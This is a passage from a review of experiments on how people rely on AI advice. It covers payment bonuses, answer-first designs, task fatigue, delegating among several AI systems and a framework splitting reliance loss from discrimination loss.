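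Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct answers that people find on their own. To cancel the distortion, the bonus has to equal e / h, or about 2.7 pence in the example. They tested two versions with 180 participants, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to follow the answer or solve the task themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved the task themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had solved the task themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

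| | Standard pay | Bonus on every photo | Bonus when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to follow the AI | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photos finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers (accuracy × photos) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses cut reliance by more than half and barely changed accuracy. One reason is that many participants clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus. Participants clicked "solve" and gave the AI's answer 45% of the time when every photo carried a bonus, compared with 17% under standard pay. Some of them will have reached the same answer on their own, but others wrote that they did it for the money. The result fits Schoeffer and colleagues' warning against treating reliance and decision quality as the same thing.

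The targeted bonus helped most on photos that people classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. On photos that the AI classifies better, participants followed it much less often, which Holstein and colleagues call underreliance. Accuracy on those photos still rose, from 81.4% to 87.1%, so following the AI less often doesn't seem to have hurt accuracy. Participants who could earn the bonus worked more slowly, finishing fewer photos and giving about one fewer correct answer each than those on standard pay.

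The paper reports the one-point differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, which is hard to believe. The gap between standard pay and the targeted bonus is 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, but the paper reports 5.04. The weights in the analysis probably made the sample look much larger than it was. The drop in reliance is large enough that this problem doesn't change that result.

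In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) varied how much money participants could lose through errors. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw an AI's verdict and judged again. In the first experiment, 40 participants expected fixed pay, and 45 expected a bonus that shrank with every error. An error cost 80 cents of a possible $2 on eight reviews and 10 cents of a possible $1 on eight others. Compared with fixed pay, the high stakes made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, and the low stakes made them worse at resisting it when it was wrong. Haduong and Smith conclude that people use AI advice more appropriately when more is at stake.

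Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, so participants did no better than guessing on average. The researchers had also chosen reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half. When people and the AI are about equally accurate, such a design can show changes in reliance but hardly any loss of accuracy from it.

The difference in stakes was also smaller than it looked. The penalty per error was eight times as large on the high-stakes reviews, but three errors there erased the whole $2 bonus, so someone who guessed on all eight reviews could expect to keep only 9 cents. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% added 14 cents to the expected bonus on the high-stakes reviews and 8 cents on the low-stakes ones, so the incentive to be careful was less than twice as strong.

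Performance pay can also increase reliance. Irlenbusch reports that Greiner and colleagues (2026) found that people relied more on algorithmic advice when they were paid for performance, individually or in a tournament, than when they received a fixed sum. But in the film experiments, a bonus made people ask the AI less often. Both results would make sense if incentives lead people to think harder about whether the advice is good.

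### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

Asking people to answer before they see the advice gives a useful benchmark, but it may also change how they use the advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which answering first reduced overreliance, presumably because it forced people to think for themselves.

Spillner and colleagues found the opposite. Their 298 participants judged whether each of 15 university students was likely to graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was correct for 11 of the 15. About half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the others first gave their own answer. Answering first raised the estimated odds of agreeing with the AI when it was wrong by about 58%, which would turn a 50% chance into 61%. The researchers suggest that people who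 had already spent time on a case were more open to a second opinion.

The finding rests on only four wrong AI predictions, and everyone received £3 regardless of performance. Participants who answered first also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall (p = .06), so they may have regained on correct predictions some of the accuracy they lost on wrong ones. Their first answers were right 67% of the time. Final accuracy across both groups was 73%, the same as the AI's alone.

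Many other studies also ask participants for an answer before giving them advice. If answering first changes reliance, these studies measure how people behave after an unaided attempt, which many real users of AI never make. This is less of a problem for comparisons between an AI and a human adviser, because both groups answer in the same order. These comparisons could still mislead if answering first affected reliance on an AI more than reliance on a person.

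Researchers also choose whether advice appears automatically or people have to seek it out. Liu and Sinchaisri designed their forecasting game to study the two separately. In one part, recommendations appear automatically, and in another, participants must enter a code within a time limit to get advice from the personal AI. People who don't ask for advice can't be misled by it, so an experiment that shows everyone the advice may overstate the harm from an AI that people rarely consult.

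### Long series of similar tasks

*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) lists seven studies that found overreliance and gave participants 20 to 50 similar tasks. People might get tired or bored over that many tasks and start accepting whatever the AI suggests. To test this, the researchers asked 47 participants to read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options, with predictions from a simple statistical model. Every block of five tasks contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance over time.

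Among people who did all 50 tasks in one session, the fitted share of wrong predictions accepted rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the average time per task fell from about 24 seconds to 10. By this estimate, average overreliance across all ten blocks is about 7 points higher than in the first block, so long series would explain only a modest part of the overreliance in such studies.

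The rise in overreliance may come not from tiredness but from growing trust in an AI that is right four times out of five. To separate the explanations, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do the tasks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. This didn't reduce overreliance, and in one analysis the people with short sessions overrelied more. But participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tedious, and the researchers leave the question open.

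This problem can't explain the results of the fund experiment, where investors made one choice with advice, or the film experiments, which had six questions. It matters more for the experiment with 80 faces and for Voorter's simplified trust game, in which participants received advice 32 times. Neither of those two experiments found a significant difference between the AI and the person, but boredom might have hidden one by making people treat all advisers alike.

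### One AI or a choice of several

Most experiments give participants a single AI of fixed quality. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people instead made 30 decisions each about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and each time could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. A correct answer earned 10 pence. New systems replaced the old ones after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

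The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were poor, and what participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was always high for good systems and misleadingly high for a third of the poor ones. The researchers assumed that people alone would be right about 55% of the time. The chance of a correct answer from an AI follows from the mix of systems, and the last column shows how often participants with and without labels actually delegated:

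| Poor systems | AI right if chosen at random | AI right if chosen by its label | Share of decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% |

When poor systems were rare, participants should have delegated every decision, but they kept 40%. When nearly all the systems were poor, they should have delegated none, but they delegated a third. Without labels, the first mistake reduces correct answers by about 5 per 100 decisions and the second by about 11. An experiment with only the best mix of systems would have shown underreliance, and one with only the worst mix would have shown overreliance, although the participants came from the same pool and had the same pay. Participants delegated more when good systems were more common, but they adjusted far too little.

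The accuracy labels didn't change how often people delegated, but they helped people pick better systems. Participants with labels got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten decisions than those without when three systems were poor, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were poor, the gain was small and not significant. A study that recorded only delegation rates would have missed the labels' benefit.

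In another group, 30 participants could identify with certainty the one good system among the ten. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and earned about 49 pence less than if they had delegated them all. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust of AI as reasons. They had no group that could delegate to an equally accurate person, so they cannot tell how much of this reluctance is specific to AI.

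### Relying too often or on the wrong answers

The overall rate of following an AI can look sensible while people follow it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues developed a way to measure the two problems separately. They consider only the questions on which the person's own answer differs from the AI's, because on the rest it makes no difference which one the person follows. The reliance level is the share of these questions on which the person ends up with the AI's answer. They then compare four payoffs:

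- The baseline is what people would earn by always following the AI or never following it, whichever pays more.
- The benchmark is what an ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing, question by question, the source that is more likely to be right given the available information.
- The constrained benchmark is what the same ideal decision-maker would earn if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did.
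- The actual payoff is what the participant earned.

The two losses are then

reliance loss = benchmark − constrained benchmark

discrimination loss = constrained benchmark − actual payoff

Guo and colleagues divide both by the benchmark minus the baseline, which is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources.

In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions about images, so one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 blurry images but only 30% of the 40 images with unusual objects. The person follows the AI on 50 of the blurry images and 20 of the unusual ones.

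| Strategy | AI followed on blurry images | AI followed on unusual images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 |
| Always follow it (baseline) | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Ideal choice (benchmark) | 60 | 0 | 76 |
| Ideal choice when following it 70 times | 60 | 10 | 72 |
| The participant | 50 | 20 | 62 |

The participant overrelies on the AI, with a reliance rate of 70% when the best rate is 60%. This loses them only 4 correct answers, or 25% of the possible gain of 16, while following the AI on the wrong images loses them 10, or 62.5%.

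By the usual count, this participant accepts 24 wrong answers from the AI and rejects 14 right ones, so a researcher might conclude that they should trust the AI less. But if they followed the AI on only 60% of images, cutting back in the same proportion on both kinds, they would get about 59 answers right, three fewer than before. They need to learn which images the AI is bad at, and a general warning about AI would make their results worse.

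One of the three published experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed resembled this example. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with AI help, and the researchers suspected that explanations had made them overrely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this caused very little loss. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from adding their judgement, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

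*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar problem with newer interfaces that show more of the AI's advice. The interface changed how often participants followed the advice but not how well they told correct advice from flawed advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and its advice was correct in about two-thirds of these.

The framework requires a first answer from every participant, and collecting that answer may itself change reliance. Its benchmark is also hard to estimate when every question is different. The main analysis gives the ideal decision-maker the results themselves, so this person in effect knows which source turned out to be right. This standard is impossible to meet and makes the discrimination loss too large. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and report that their conclusions held.

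None of the reanalysed experiments had a human adviser. Applying the same method to both an AI arm and a human arm would show whether an AI label makes people follow advice more often, makes them worse at spotting bad advice, or both. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment with faces, participants seemed unable to tell good guidance from bad, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

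### What participants could have known

An average loss does not necessarily mean that the person made a mistake. Irlenbusch argues that researchers should judge reliance against evidence of how trustworthy the system is. On this view, overreliance means following an AI despite evidence that it is unreliable or biased, and underreliance means rejecting a useful one despite credible evidence that it performs well. Irlenbusch also allows that people may refuse AI on principle, for example because they value their own agency.

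This is a stricter test than a loss in expected pay. People who followed wrong answers about obscure films would pass it, because they had no sign that the AI was bad at these questions. Hullman's *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) argues more generally that researchers have to give participants the information needed to find the best decision before they can blame a loss on bias.

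By this standard, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants are among the clearest cases of misplaced reliance, because they knew that the agents performed better than they did and still delegated too little. The investors in the fund experiment could also have worked out the better fund from the fees alone. The buyers in Hanaki and colleagues' first experiment started with no information about accuracy, so their early losses can't show that they misread the evidence.

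The two standards suit different purposes. A bank estimating how much a faulty chatbot will cost its customers needs to measure the loss in pay, whether or not the customers could have known better. A researcher testing whether people reason badly about AI needs to first give them evidence they can use to judge it.

### Whether participants believe the researchers

Comparing an AI with a person works only if participants believe what they hear about the source. Irlenbusch includes studies from outside economics only if they pay participants by results and don't deceive them. Several of the experiments described here would not meet these criteria. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment with faces and in Voorter's trust game, the experimenters made up the advice. Haduong and Smith threatened to deduct money for errors but gave everyone the same $5 bonus to guarantee a fair wage.

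Researchers use deception because it gives them full control over the advice. Both Logg and colleagues and Herold and colleagues avoided it by describing their sources truthfully, but this limits researchers to advice the sources really gave.

Even when a study uses no deception, participants may doubt that their adviser is human. Maier and colleagues told participants that the study involved no deception, but 36% of those with a human adviser, and 40% of the advisers themselves, did not believe they were talking to a person. If the doubters reacted as they would have to an AI, the measured effect of the source would be 64% of the true effect, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6.4. Excluding the doubters doesn't fully solve the problem, because it removes people only from the human-adviser group, and those who remain may be more trusting than the average person in the AI group.

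Online samples add to these doubts. Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions because people failed attention checks, were distracted or used AI to answer the open questions. The remaining participants were probably more careful than the people who usually click through AI advice. Secret use of AI is a particular problem in groups that are supposed to work alone, since a good chatbot would raise their scores and make the loss in the group given AI look larger. This can't have happened often in the film experiments, because people without AI got only about 28% of the answers right, while newer models were frequently correct on all but the hardest question.

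Irlenbusch treats laboratory and online experiments as good evidence of what causes people to rely on AI, but weaker evidence of how large the effects are elsewhere. Field studies such as the one in the savings bank are closer to ordinary decisions, but their results may depend on the organisation and its customers.

### Advice from older models

Most of the advice in these experiments came from systems older than the ones people use now. Haduong and Smith used a basic text classifier, and Zhang and colleagues used a logistic regression. Shaw and Nave's chatbot ran on GPT-4o. Even Maier and colleagues, in a November 2026 paper, used ChatGPT-5.5.

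An experiment's age matters least when researchers set the advice. Shaw and Nave decided when their chatbot would be wrong, so their estimate of how often people accept a wrong answer doesn't depend on GPT-4o's error rate. That estimate could still change with newer models, which may generate more convincing arguments for wrong answers, and with users who have got used to models that are usually right.

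Better models could therefore increase overreliance, as usually measured by the share of wrong answers people accept, and still reduce the harm. Suppose an older AI is wrong on 20% of questions and people accept 60% of its wrong answers, while a newer one is wrong on 5% and people accept 90% of its wrong answers. Accepted errors fall from 12 to 4.5 per 100 questions, although people have become much worse at catching the AI's errors. An experiment that showed participants only wrong answers would measure the rise from 60% to 90% but not the fall in accepted errors.
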